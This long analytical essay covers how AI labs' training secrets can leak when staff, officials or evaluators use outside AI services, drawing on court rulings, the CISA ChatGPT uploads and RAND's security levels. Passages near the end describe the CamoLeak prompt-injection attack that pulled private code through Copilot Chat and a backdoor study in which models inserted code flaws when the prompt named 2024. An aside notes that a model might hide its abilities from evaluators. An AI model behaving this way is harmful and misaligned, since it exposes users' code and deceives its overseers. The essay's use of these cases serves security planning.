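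The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed Trinidad's trade secret claim without deciding whether OpenAI had copied anything. In its *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss First Amended Complaint*, the court said she had not described any reasonable measures to keep the frameworks secret. It also said that by developing them in ChatGPT, she had disclosed them to OpenAI, which had no duty to keep them confidential. Trinidad argued that OpenAI's terms made her the owner of ChatGPT's answers, but the court said ownership was irrelevant because a person can own an idea that is no longer secret.

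In this California case, OpenAI argued that Trinidad had given up her secrets by typing them into ChatGPT, but in New York it argued that users' conversations contained confidential and proprietary information that deserved protection from the Times. These positions are in tension but not strictly contradictory, since someone can have a privacy interest in information that isn't a trade secret. Still, a lab should not assume that a provider that defends its users' privacy in one case will treat their ideas as secrets in another.

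*Trinidad* is a direct ruling but a fairly weak precedent. It comes from a single trial court, and no lawyer argued Trinidad's side. She had a consumer account, and she told the court that she had published some of her work online, which would weaken any claim of secrecy. IPWatchdog's *Navigating Recent Developments in Generative AI and Trade Secret Protection* (2026) predicts that *Trinidad* and *Heppner* will begin a long period in which courts work out the rules.

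In *Is Your Secret Safe with AI* (2026), the law firm Ropes & Gray says early decisions have been strict about public AI tools, but the result depends on the provider's terms and settings. It recommends contracts that forbid training on the customer's data, limit human review, require confidentiality, and give the customer rights to deletion and audits. These terms reduce the legal risk but don't remove it. Zero data retention (ZDR) would help a lab show that it had been careful, but a promise to delete a secret doesn't commit the provider to keeping it confidential, so the contract should include both commitments.

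### When an employee breaks the rules

Heppner and Trinidad each disclosed their own information. Neither decision covers the typical workplace leak, in which an employee discloses the employer's secret, perhaps against the employer's rules.

The employer would probably argue that its precautions had to be reasonable but didn't have to work every time. A lab could point to a written policy, staff training, approved business accounts, and software that blocks uploads to personal ones. Its argument would be much weaker if managers did nothing despite knowing that half the team used personal accounts. National Law Review's *The AI Knows Too Much* (2026) concludes that, for now, the burden of preventing these leaks falls squarely on employers.

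Courts still protect trade secrets in disputes involving AI. Faegre Drinker's *Defendants’ AI Agent’s Actions Expose Them to Sanctions* (2026) reports that in July 2026 a California judge found a former employee had violated an order protecting his old employer's information, because he kept running AI agents that had been built with that information or could still access it. The ruling shows that an owner can get a court to act quickly, but it does not show how the court would respond if the employer's own staff had pasted the same information into a chatbot.

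That could easily come up in a dispute between labs. Suppose a researcher leaves for a rival and takes an unpublished training method, and the old lab sues. The rival's lawyers could ask for records of how the old lab's staff used outside AI services. If they found that a colleague had pasted the method into a personal ChatGPT account a year earlier, they would cite *Trinidad* and argue that the method was no longer a secret when the researcher left, even if nobody at OpenAI had read the prompt. The old lab might still win, especially if the colleague had broken a rule that it enforced.

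## Officials and evaluators: the CISA uploads and the rules for government staff

A frontier lab can choose which AI tools its own staff use, but it has much less control over the tools used by the government testers and outside evaluators who examine its models. These people may know the lab's unreleased results and the weak points of its safeguards, and they too write reports and analyse data, which they might do with outside AI services.

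In two cases from 2025, officials exposed their work through ChatGPT. In the US, CISA's security software flagged uploads by the agency's acting head. In the other case, OpenAI read a Chinese official's conversations and published what it found. Neither case is known to have involved an AI lab's secrets.

### An exception for the head of CISA

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helps protect US government networks and critical infrastructure from hackers. It is part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which blocked ChatGPT for most of its employees in 2025. Madhu Gottumukkala became CISA's acting director that May. Politico's *Trump's acting cyber chief uploaded sensitive files* (2026) reports that soon after arriving, he asked the chief information officer's office for special permission to use ChatGPT and got it.

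Over the summer he uploaded contracting documents to the public version of the chatbot, according to four DHS officials who spoke to Politico anonymously because they feared retribution. They said none of the files was classified, but they included documents marked "for official use only", a label for information that the government considers sensitive and doesn't intend to release.

CISA's security sensors flagged the uploads in August 2025, with several warnings in the first week, according to one of the officials. The sensors were meant to stop this kind of disclosure, but they seem only to have reported it. An exception to a block could easily cause this, because it lets the user reach the website while the monitoring software keeps checking the traffic.

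Politico wrote that OpenAI could use anything uploaded to the public version to help answer other people's prompts. This is possible but somewhat overstated, because it depends on the user's training setting, and the experiments on memorisation suggest that a model would be unlikely to repeat a file it had seen once.

It is much more certain that OpenAI received a copy. If Gottumukkala had a consumer account, the New York court order in force that summer would probably have required OpenAI to keep the files even if he deleted them.

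### The agency's reply and the internal review

CISA's public affairs director, Marci McCarthy, did not deny the uploads. She said Gottumukkala "was granted permission to use ChatGPT with DHS controls in place" and the use was "short-term and limited". The agency said he last used it in mid-July 2025, under a temporary exception that some other employees also had. Hansen, a reporter at the trade publication MeriTalk, received a similar statement and pointed out that the July date doesn't fit the warnings in August.

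Both dates could be right if the software checked some uploads late, but only the logs could show whether that happened. The difference matters because any use after the exception ended would clearly have broken the rules.

Staff who are allowed to use ChatGPT also aren't necessarily allowed to upload every document to it. CISA mentioned "DHS controls" in its statement but didn't describe them, so outsiders can't tell whether the exception covered files marked for official use only.

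Senior DHS officials reviewed whether the uploads had harmed government security. The department's acting general counsel and chief information officer took part, and Gottumukkala discussed with senior officials what he had uploaded. He also met CISA's chief information officer, Robert Costello, and its chief counsel to discuss how to handle such material. DHS policy requires security officials to investigate the cause and effect of such an exposure and consider discipline, which can range from retraining to the loss of a security clearance. Politico could not establish what the review concluded.

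One of the officials told Politico that Gottumukkala had "forced CISA's hand" to get ChatGPT and then abused it. That is one anonymous person's view, but it points to a general problem with exceptions, since the office that handled the request worked for the man who made it. A lab's security team would be in a similar position if the head of research, who knows more secrets than most people at the lab, asked to use a rival's coding agent.

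### Grassley's questions and Gottumukkala's transfer

Senator Chuck Grassley (2026), who chairs the Judiciary Committee, sent Gottumukkala eight questions on 5 February and asked for answers within two weeks. He asked why Gottumukkala had needed the public version, what limits applied to his use, whether he planned to continue, and whether anyone had asked OpenAI to remove the uploaded files. He also requested those files and an unredacted copy of the review.

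The list of files would be the best evidence of how serious the exposure was, but no answers appear to be public. Grassley wrote to the next acting director in June 2026 and referred to his earlier letter, but did not mention a reply.

On 26 February, a week after Grassley's deadline, DHS had moved Gottumukkala to its headquarters as director of strategic implementation. A senior official said he had done "a remarkable job in a thankless task", according to Axios' *CISA acting director shifted to new role at DHS* (2026). The trade publication Cybersecurity Dive listed the uploads among several controversies during his time at CISA. He had also failed a polygraph test, which DHS called unsanctioned, and clashed with Costello, whom he managed to remove hours before his own transfer. The transfer had several possible reasons, so it is weak evidence that the department considered the uploads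 serious.

Grassley's June letter was about a potentially more damaging leak. A contractor's employee had reportedly kept passwords and cloud keys for CISA systems in a public folder named "Private-CISA" on the code-sharing site GitHub. Some of the keys reportedly still worked 48 hours after the folder went offline. CISA said it had no indication that anyone had compromised sensitive data.

An outside coding agent working in that folder could have sent the same keys to its provider, though this leak did not involve a chatbot.

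### How OpenAI read a Chinese official's account

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) has ten pages on a single ChatGPT account. OpenAI banned the account, which it linked to an unnamed person associated with Chinese law enforcement.

The user mostly asked ChatGPT to edit regular status reports on "cyber special operations", covert campaigns to silence critics of the Chinese Communist Party and influence opinion abroad. Lyngaas reports in *A Chinese official's use of ChatGPT accidentally revealed a global intimidation operation* that OpenAI said the official had used the chatbot like a diary.

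In mid-October 2025, the user also asked ChatGPT for help with a plan to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who was about to become Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. At the end of the month, the user asked it to polish a status report on what OpenAI says was clearly the same campaign. OpenAI could therefore follow the campaign from plan to launch despite the refusal.

The status reports contained details that an organisation would normally keep to itself. One said that 300 people in the user's province worked on these operations. Another said the user's unit had made over 50,000 posts on more than 200 Western platforms, and that fewer than 150 of them had received over 300 shares or comments. By that measure, the success rate was below:

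150 / 50,000 = 0.3%.

A lab's equivalent would be the scores of an unreleased model. The reports also named AI models that the province's teams had tried, including DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5.

OpenAI's investigators then compared the reports with public material. They found an unusual hashtag from the Takaichi campaign on X, Blogspot and the Japanese art site Pixiv from late October, alongside memes attacking her. A phrase in another prompt matched the logo of a website OpenAI had tied to a Chinese influence campaign in 2024. The user had also described a scheme to fake a dissident's death with an obituary and photos of a gravestone, and Voice of America had reported a matching rumour in 2023.

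Some of OpenAI's conclusions rest on the user's word. Because the reports referred to similar teams in other provinces, OpenAI concluded that at least hundreds of people across China were doing this work. It said it could not prove or disprove every claim, and it could not confirm which AI models the teams had used. People also exaggerate in reports to their superiors. The matches with public posts are the most convincing evidence because outsiders can look for the posts. OpenAI mostly described the prompts without reproducing them.

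OpenAI had a reason to investigate this user that it wouldn't have with most customers. But once the investigators read the account, they learned about a whole organisation's staffing, methods, results and plans from one person's editing requests.

If the user's reports were accurate, the organisation ran AI models on its own machines for tasks such as monitoring and translation. That would have kept much of its work away from OpenAI, but summaries of it went there anyway. A lab could make the same mistake by barring outside coding agents from its training code but letting a manager use ChatGPT to edit the weekly research update. Even a one-page update would reveal what each team had tried, what had worked and what was coming next.

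CISA detected its leak within weeks at most, and no public evidence suggests that anyone at OpenAI read the files. The Chinese official's employer may have learned of its leak from OpenAI's publication.

### What government testers know

Government testers hold information that a rival lab would find far more useful than CISA's contracts. The main US testing body, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until recently. It had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often give it versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, so it can measure what a model can do when it doesn't refuse.

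Its UK counterpart, the AI Security Institute, does similar work with a much larger budget. In September 2025, Anthropic said it had given both bodies unprotected models, details of how its safeguards were designed, and a record of known vulnerabilities. This security information could help someone get harmful answers out of Claude.

The EU's AI Office tests models less but can demand more documents. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of general-purpose models must give the office technical documentation on request, covering their training methods and the reasons for their main design choices. Some of this documentation may contain algorithmic insights. The Act requires officials to protect trade secrets and source code.

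| Body | What it can receive | What a rival could learn |
|---|---|---|
| US testing centre | Unreleased models, often with safeguards reduced or removed | Unreleased results and weak points in safeguards |
| UK AI Security Institute | Unreleased models and details of safeguards | Much the same |
| EU AI Office | Technical documentation, including design choices and evaluation results | Training methods as well as results |
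| Evaluators working inside labs | Access that depends on the agreement | Potentially anything they see or hear at work |

A tester could reveal an important result in a very short prompt. Suppose an unreleased model has broken into a simulated company network in 31 of 40 attempts, and the tester asks a chatbot how to work out the margin of error. The usual formula gives:

31 / 40 ≈ 78%, with a margin of 1.96 × √(0.775 × 0.225 / 40) ≈ 13 percentage points.

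The chatbot needs only the numbers 31 and 40. But if the tester explains what the numbers refer to, or names the model, the chatbot's provider learns that a competitor is about to release a model with strong hacking abilities.

Testers also hold secrets from several competing labs. The US centre announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May, and it already worked with OpenAI and Anthropic. An official who asked ChatGPT to turn the results of all five into a table would show OpenAI the results of four competitors. Lab staff could not normally make that mistake, because they don't have their competitors' results.

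More people may now have access to this material. NIST says experts from across government can take part in its evaluations. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, cites two former officials who say the centre's staff were recently asked to report informally to a White House office as well. The centre, now renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), has no permanent leader and a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its UK counterpart's. A small organisation that keeps changing directors may find it harder to write and enforce rules on AI tools, though nothing public suggests that the centre has leaked anything.

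The centre has also stopped publishing its evaluations. The national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, was among the officials who told it to stop, according to a Wall Street Journal report described by Gizmodo. Gizmodo expected the centre to keep testing models internally. If a testing body publishes its main results on the day a model comes out, a leak of them matters only before that day, but results that are never published may be worth stealing for as long as people use the model.

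An executive order in June 2026 made CISA, the Treasury and the National Security Agency jointly responsible for setting up a classified process for testing AI models, according to the Brennan Center, a US law and policy institute. CISA, whose acting head uploaded its contracts to ChatGPT in 2025, may therefore come to handle test results from frontier labs.

NIST's agreements allow for testing in classified environments, which should help. Governments generally keep classified computers separate from the internet, so a tester can't paste a file from one into a public chatbot. But a tester can still remember a result and type it into an ordinary computer, and much of the work around a test, such as scheduling and debugging, may happen on ordinary computers.

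### Government rules on outside AI services

The rules for US federal staff vary by agency because the White House budget office told agencies in April 2025 to write their own policies on generative AI. DHS blocks ChatGPT by default but offers its own chatbot, DHSChat, which it has set up to keep prompts and documents inside federal networks.

Some US officials routinely use commercial AI tools for sensitive work. Graham (2026) reports in *VA watchdog uses AI to help compile healthcare facility audits* that the inspector general of the Department of Veterans Affairs, who audits its hospitals and clinics, uses Microsoft's Copilot Chat to review interview transcripts, documents and questionnaire responses from inspections. An AI evaluator handles much the same kinds of material. Microsoft is only a software supplier to a hospital inspector, but it is also a competitor of the company under inspection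 when an evaluator inspects Google DeepMind or xAI.

In the UK, Cabinet Office guidance first issued in 2023 told civil servants never to enter classified or sensitive information, or anything that revealed what the government intended to do, into public chatbots. The European Commission's guidelines from the same year were stricter, telling staff never to share anything that wasn't already public with an online AI model. The Commission has since built its own chatbot, GPT@EC.

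The Commission's rule clearly forbids the tester's question about 31 successes in 40 attempts, because the result isn't public. A UK tester would have to recognise that the result was sensitive, which seems obvious for a hacking score but less so for code that happens to contain an unreleased model's name. DHS relies more on technical controls, which would stop the question from reaching ChatGPT unless the person asking had an exception, as Gottumukkala did.

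Approved tools are harder to judge. A government approves an AI service after deciding it can trust the service with its own information. It may negotiate a separate version that doesn't train on prompts and runs in a protected cloud. That would probably be enough for CISA's contracts. But a lab also needs to know which company runs the service, because an official could follow every rule and still send one lab's results to another lab. A chatbot that runs entirely on government computers would avoid this, even if it used a lab's model, as long as that lab couldn't see the prompts.

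Governments also ban particular providers, but for other reasons. In March 2025, bureaus of the US Commerce Department, which includes NIST, told staff not to use DeepSeek on government devices because they were concerned about a Chinese company receiving American government data. The ban gives US labs some protection from a Chinese rival, but it doesn't stop staff from entering one US lab's secrets into another US lab's service.

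The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic had even less to do with leaks by staff. In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to end Anthropic's contract unless it loosened the safeguards on its model, Lyngaas reported. The Pentagon later designated the company a supply-chain risk. In September, a federal appeals court upheld the designation and accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026). Removing a provider reduces the number of companies that receive officials' prompts, but here that was a side effect.

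Stricter rules may apply to people who test frontier models. NIST did not say in its May announcement which AI tools its evaluators may use on labs' material. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing such models in August 2026 but had not released it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It later declined to give key documents about the framework to a nonprofit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. It is unclear whether the framework covers testers' use of chatbots.

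The labs that take part have presumably seen the framework and could ask for such a rule privately. Secrecy about the framework makes it harder for outsiders to tell whether they have asked.

### Evaluators who work inside the labs

Private evaluators can see even more than government testers. METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities, examined OpenAI's GPT-5 before its August 2025 release. OpenAI gave METR access to the model's reasoning traces, the steps a model writes out before it answers, and answered questions about how it had trained the model. Labs often hide full reasoning traces from customers, partly because competitors could use them for distillation.

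Since then, Anthropic and OpenAI have invited some evaluators to work inside the companies. Anthropic named Faculty, which belongs to the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator in September 2026. In October, it gave six METR staff access similar to an employee's (*An update on independent evaluators*, October 2026). Evaluators working inside a company may learn about research unrelated to their tests just by reading internal messages or talking to people at lunch.

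The labs have worried that embedded reviewers could take trade secrets to rivals, according to *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026). The ideas discussed included having lab staff watch the reviewers and forbidding anyone to work at two labs at once.

Much of the negotiation was about publication. Two people who knew about the talks said both companies wanted strict control over what reviewers could publish until at least early October. Anthropic replied that evaluators it had worked with before choose their own methods and decide what to publish, but that it keeps the right to approve reports by new evaluators while they learn how its models work. OpenAI said it usually removes secret details without seeking to approve whole reports, and that reviewers can disclose when it has made large cuts. Reuters reported that one contract it saw lets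 review firms publish confidential details without the company's consent.

Labs have good reason to care about publication, but they review a report only after someone has written it. Suppose an evaluator at OpenAI uses Claude to shorten a 60-page write-up of findings to 20 pages. A week later, OpenAI removes three paragraphs about a new training method and approves the rest. The public never sees those paragraphs, but Anthropic has already received them with the rest of the 60 pages.

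The same evaluator might never consider taking a job at Anthropic or sending it a document, but could still leak OpenAI's information by entering it into Claude. A ban on working at two labs wouldn't prevent this, and an OpenAI employee watching the evaluator might not question an open Claude window, because chatbots are commonly used in the office.

The terms Stan describes deal with people and publications. A term about AI tools would have to name the services an evaluator may use for each lab's material, because the right choice depends on the lab. Claude on a business account might be acceptable for notes on Anthropic's own models, since Anthropic already has most of that information, but not for notes on OpenAI's. An evaluator that works for five labs might need five different arrangements, or one model that it runs on its own computers for all of them.

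A lab may be able to enforce such a term on its own premises. If evaluators work only on laptops that the lab manages, it can block outside services and provide its own model for drafting and analysis. But the lab could then see what the evaluators were asking, including questions about problems they had not yet reported. An evaluator who suspects that a model is hiding its abilities would be unwise to discuss this with a chatbot whose logs the model's developer can read. Using a rival's chatbot would keep the suspicion from the lab but might give the lab's secrets to the rival.

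## How security proposals for AI labs treat this path

Most security proposals for AI labs deal with model weights. A rule designed to keep 2 terabytes of weights inside a data centre does little to stop a researcher from describing a training method to a rival's chatbot. The most detailed plan for protecting ideas covers outside AI tools directly, but only at the fourth of its five security levels.

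Departing staff and deliberate theft have probably harmed AI companies more so far than staff use of outside AI services. But a lab can prevent most leaks through these services fairly cheaply by giving the people who know its best ideas a good in-house tool and blocking the outside ones.

### Proposals written for weights

Much of the later work builds on *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), which sets out five security levels. Each level is a set of measures meant to stop more capable attackers than the level below it, from amateurs at level 1 to the world's best-resourced spies at level 5.

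RAND left model architecture, training data and source code out of scope, partly because stolen weights are immediately useful and partly because weights are easier to guard. Many researchers and engineers need to know a model's architecture, which is small enough to leave "in the mind of an engineer", but few need to copy the full weights.

Some of RAND's general measures would apply to chatbots. At level 1, a lab expects employees to keep sensitive information on the lab's devices, networks and cloud accounts, and trusts them to do so. This rule would forbid pasting a training script into a personal ChatGPT account but wouldn't prevent it. At level 2, the security team reviews every new vendor. A rival lab could pass a review that checks how well a vendor protects data from outsiders, even though the rival would want the data.

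The higher levels add protections that suit only large files. At level 4, hardware limits how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights. Suppose the limit is 1 gigabyte a day. Stealing 2 terabytes of weights would then take:

2,000 gigabytes ÷ 1 gigabyte a day = 2,000 days, or about five and a half years.

A 2,000-byte description of a training method would get through in less than a fifth of a second.

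Leopold Aschenbrenner argued for the opposite priority in *Situational Awareness*, published at about the same time. He thought the ideas labs were then developing could be worth as much to a rival as ten times more computing power, and that labs were hardly protecting them. He complained that labs kept secrets on online services that were easy to hack, and that staff gossiped at parties. His remedies included vetting staff, dividing up secrets and eventually moving the work to isolated, guarded facilities. That last step would cut staff off from outside AI services and everything else online.

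In its April 2025 security forecast, the AI Futures Project expects the priority to shift from algorithmic secrets to model weights as models improve. In the accompanying AI 2027 scenario, the worst leak for a lab in early 2025 is of its algorithmic secrets. About a year later, the worst leak is the theft of a model that can help with research, because the thief could use it to speed up its own work by nearly 50%. Once a model can produce new ideas, a thief who has its weights can use it to produce them too.

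### What labs have promised and what laws require

The labs' safety frameworks mostly follow RAND's approach. In them, a lab promises stronger protections once a model reaches a certain level of ability. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework recommends security levels based on RAND's to prevent weight theft. When Anthropic applied a stricter standard to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it described limits on the flow of data out of the systems that hold the model's weights. OpenAI's 2025 framework also ties stronger security controls to a model's abilities.

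These protections can leave ideas uncovered, because a researcher may discover a valuable training method on a model far too small to trigger any of them. Labs may well have strict internal rules on outside AI tools, but outsiders have little basis in the published frameworks for judging those rules.

SB 53, a California law that took effect in January 2026, also focuses on weights. It requires large AI developers to publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfers. Developers must report the theft of weights as a "critical safety incident" only if it leads to death or injury. The list of incidents does not include the loss of a training method. The law does let developers redact trade secrets from the documents they publish.

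The EU's rules are slightly broader. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to provide adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure, and the act's introductory text mentions securing algorithms as well as weights. The EU's voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, lists specific measures, such as controls on network access, protection against phishing and rules for removable drives. Its most detailed measures concern unreleased weights. A lab could probably follow the whole code and still let researchers use a rival's coding agent on their training code.

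### RAND's plan for protecting ideas

In July 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended RAND's five levels to algorithmic insights, after consulting 20 experts. They list 44 ways to steal an insight, six of which had no equivalent in RAND's work on weights. These six include reading a screen over someone's shoulder and drawing a researcher into a seemingly innocent conversation.

Outside AI services seem to fit two of the 44. One is vendors with access to information, which covers cloud companies, contractors and tools such as Slack, GitHub and Notion. The other is leaks through coding assistants. The authors worry mainly about in-house assistants that can search a lab's entire codebase, because these may show one team's secrets to another.

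One of their examples, though, is an outside service, GitHub Copilot Chat. In 2025, researchers demonstrated a flaw in it called CamoLeak, which let attackers extract source code and access keys from private repositories. The attack relied on prompt injection, or hiding instructions in text that an AI tool will read. An outside tool can therefore leak a lab's code to a third party even if the provider keeps its promises.

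The levels are cumulative. This table gives the attacker at each level and the measure that bears most directly on outside AI services.

| Level | Attacker, roughly | Most relevant measure for ideas |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One amateur with a few days and $1,000 | Confidentiality agreements that explicitly cover insights |
| 2 | One professional with several weeks and $10,000 | No sending sensitive insights through uncontrolled channels, such as personal email |
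| 3 | Ten professionals with several months and $1 million, or an insider | Data-loss prevention, a list of approved websites, and no personal devices for AI research |
| 4 | 100 specialists with a year and $10 million | No cloud-based coding assistants from outside vendors |
| 5 | 1,000 specialists with several years and $1 billion | The most sensitive work happens on networks with no outside connection |

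At level 2, a lab could treat a personal chatbot account as an uncontrolled channel, but it would have no clear reason to forbid an approved business account with a rival. At level 3, the rival's chatbot is allowed only if the lab puts it on its list of approved websites. Level 4 is the first level at which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say plainly that developers who handle sensitive insights should not use these assistants.

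Level 4 seems too late to start protecting a frontier lab's best ideas from this leak path. The levels rank attackers by skill and budget, and level 4 is meant for the ordinary operations of leading state hackers. A rival that supplies a lab's coding agent doesn't need to attack anything, because the lab's researchers send it the code. The authors say that a lab might reasonably choose level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its ideas. Researchers at such a lab could still reveal their training methods to a competitor's chatbot, even if the weights were protected against foreign intelligence agencies.

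A lab doesn't have to adopt a whole level at once. The paper describes its lists as a rough guide, not a standard, and a lab could adopt the rule on coding assistants long before it needs radio shielding or biometric locks.

### The highest security level

A nonprofit task force has drafted a standard for what level 5 would involve in practice. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) lists AI research and software, along with weights, among the assets to protect. The task force has in mind a lab close to automating its own AI research, and wants labs to be able to reach level 5 by 2028 or 2029. OpenAI's security chief and Anthropic's deputy security chief contributed to the work.

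One proposed design keeps a lab's weights in small "Weight Enclaves" with a physical limit on how much data can leave. Researchers and AI systems run most experiments on a larger network around the enclaves. Neither the enclaves nor the larger network connects to outside networks, so nobody could use an outside AI service from either. The data limit protects the weights even if other defences fail, but there is no similar backup for ideas on the larger network.

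The researcher in such a building also couldn't easily bring in a chatbot's answers from outside. All outside data has to wait in a separate staging area while software screens it for attacks and people review what the software flags. If she asked a chatbot for code on an ordinary computer elsewhere, the code would have to go through this process before she could use it in the building. She would also have given the chatbot's provider whatever information she put in the question.

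Isolation on this scale takes years to build. Some of the physical requirements depend on whether the lab wants to prevent the theft of ideas as well as weights. The strictest areas have no windows, ban wireless devices and require two authorised people to be present at all times. IFP, a US think tank, has proposed a national effort to reach level 5. Until labs have such facilities, they need protections that work in an ordinary office.

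### How other secrets have left AI companies

Staff who change employers take knowledge, and sometimes files, with them. In 2026, Apple accused OpenAI and former Apple employees of stealing its trade secrets. The Information's *How an Apple iCloud Policy Fueled Employee Leaks Ahead of OpenAI Suit* reports that more than 400 former Apple employees work at OpenAI. Before the suit, Apple's lawyers had written to some of them, saying they possessed confidential material.

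People familiar with the matter blamed an Apple policy for much of this. When employees resigned, Apple cut off their access to most of its systems, but they could still open files that colleagues had shared with them. Apple has not proved its accusations, and much of the material may have left by accident. Either way, Apple could have fixed the file problem by changing a setting, but that would not have removed what 400 people remember.

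Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, took files deliberately. US prosecutors said he uploaded more than 1,000 confidential files to a personal account, mostly between May 2022 and May 2023. The files described Google's AI chips and the software that runs its AI supercomputers. He copied material into the Notes app on his work laptop and converted the notes to PDFs, which helped him avoid detection. In December 2023, Google learned that he had presented himself as the head of a start-up at an investor event in Beijing. It then searched his network activity and found the uploads. A jury convicted him in January 2026.

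In March 2026, Anthropic accidentally published around 500,000 lines of Claude Code's source code, according to *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code* (Nolan, 2026). The company had meant to release only the finished program on NPM, a site where developers share software, but it apparently uploaded the source code too. A post on X made the mistake public. Anthropic blamed human error in packaging the release and said that no customer data or passwords had leaked.

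The leak included the software that tells the model how to use tools and what limits to follow, but not the weights. RAND's definition of algorithmic insights covers this kind of software, so a competitor could have learned something useful. Days earlier, Fortune had reported that Anthropic had left close to 3,000 files open to the public. One, a draft announcement of the unreleased model Mythos, described the model's unprecedented cybersecurity risks. Nolan notes that an early version of Claude Code had exposed its source code in much the same way in February 2025.

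Staff changing employers is probably the most serious of these paths for leaking ideas. A researcher who moves to a rival can explain why a method works, say which versions failed and help rebuild it. A provider that reads prompts gets only fragments, with nobody to explain them. The experts RAND consulted also put human intelligence first, and they rated leaks through former employees as feasible for even the weakest attackers.

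Deliberate theft comes next, because a thief can pick the most valuable files and deliver them to someone who wants them. Theft can also go unnoticed for a long time. In Ding's case, Google found the main uploads about 19 months after they began.

Outside AI services and accidental publication are harder to rank. A publishing mistake reveals a secret to every competitor at once, but the company usually finds out within days. Prompts reach only one provider, which has normally promised not to misuse them, but staff send them every working day and the lab may never learn whether anyone read them. Outside AI services probably rank third if the provider is a frontier lab and last if it is an ordinary software supplier. There is no public case of a provider taking a training method from a rival's prompts, whereas Ding's theft led to a conviction.

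### One training method and seven safeguards

Suppose a researcher finds that a small model can reach the same score with 30% less computing power if its training examples are in a particular order. The gain disappears in a larger model. She wants an AI agent to read her code and results and work out why, and the best agent for the job comes from a rival. If her lab is about to spend $500 million on a training run, solving the problem could save it $150 million.

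| Safeguard | What the rival receives if the safeguard works | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on outside services | Nothing | Slower work |
| In-house models only | Nothing | Any gap in quality between the two agents |
| Open-weight model on the lab's machines | Nothing | Usually a larger gap, plus the machines to run it |
| ZDR contract | The whole method, for as long as processing takes | Some features are unavailable |
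| Data-loss prevention | Only what the software fails to recognise | False alarms and delays |
| Limiting who knows | The whole method, if someone who knows it sends it | Harder collaboration |
| Hardware-protected processing | Text that its staff should be unable to read | Immature technology |

A ban on outside services is the simplest safeguard, and a narrow ban can be cheap. Suppose it covers 50 researchers and costs each of them two hours a week for 50 weeks. At $500 an hour, the lab loses:

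50 × 2 × 50 × $500 = $2.5 million a year.

If a leak of her method would cost the lab half of its $150 million advantage, the ban pays for itself once it cuts the yearly chance of that leak by:

2.5 / 75 ≈ 3 percentage points.

It is hard to know whether a ban would achieve that, because nobody has good figures for how often prompts lead to a real loss. But the 50 researchers would presumably have more than one idea worth protecting.

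Using only in-house models keeps the method away from the rival and still gives the researcher an agent. This is probably the best option for a frontier lab, which has a strong model of its own. But the lab has to control what the agent can read. If it can search every team's files, a colleague who asks about data order may get an answer based on the researcher's secret results. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also advise against training a public model on sensitive insights without a careful review. A lab that trained its next public model on its own researchers' sessions could reveal her method to its customers.

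An open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, offers similar protection to an organisation without a strong model of its own, such as an outside evaluator. The prompts stay on the organisation's machines. Even if a rival made the model, it can't send the prompts out from a machine with no internet connection. It could still do harm in other ways. Anthropic's researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave 2024, and standard safety training failed to remove the behaviour. An organisation that uses a downloaded model on sensitive code should therefore check the code the model writes. For this researcher, her lab's own model would usually be better.

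A zero-data-retention (ZDR) contract lets her use the rival's agent and should normally leave no stored copy of her code, but the rival's computers still process the full method. That is poor protection when $150 million is at stake, though it may be good enough for fixing a bug in a calendar app.

Data-loss prevention works best on material with a recognisable form, such as a password or an exact copy of a marked file. It might stop the agent from sending her training script, but it would probably miss a message in her own words that began, "Why would the order of training examples matter less in a larger model?" Ding converted notes into PDFs, which shows how easily changing the format can help someone avoid detection.

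At level 4 of RAND's plan, the operating system marks sensitive files and any copies or files derived from them. If the researcher's agent copied results from a marked file into a new document, that document would be marked too, and the computer would block any attempt to send it to an unauthorised destination. This is much stronger than searching for keywords, but it doesn't cover information she types into her phone from memory.

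The main drawback of scanning prompts for secrets is false alarms. Suppose staff send 500,000 prompts a day, 20 of which contain a real secret. If the software catches 80% of the secrets and wrongly flags 1% of the other prompts, it produces 16 correct alerts and about 5,000 false ones, so only about one alert in 300 is real. If the software blocks every flagged prompt, thousands of harmless requests fail each day. If it only reports them, as CISA's sensors seem to have done, the secrets will have left the lab before anyone checks the alerts.

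Limiting who knows about the method doesn't stop the researcher herself, but it reduces the number of people who could make the same mistake. Suppose each person who knows it has a 1% chance a year of exposing it. With 200 such people, the chance of at least one exposure is:

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 87%.

With 20, it falls to about 18%. RAND treats this kind of separation as the main principle for protecting ideas. In one example, a researcher who chooses training data needs to know how a secret training recipe depends on that data. With no separation, a colleague pastes the full recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can see. At level 2, she gets a summary that answers her question but leaves out the recipe. At level 3, the lab gives the recipe's project a code name and logs the transfer of the summary.

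If that researcher then asked a rival's chatbot about the data, she could reveal only the summary. The separation can also slow progress, because researchers often advance their work by combining ideas from several projects, and someone who has seen only a summary may miss the connection.

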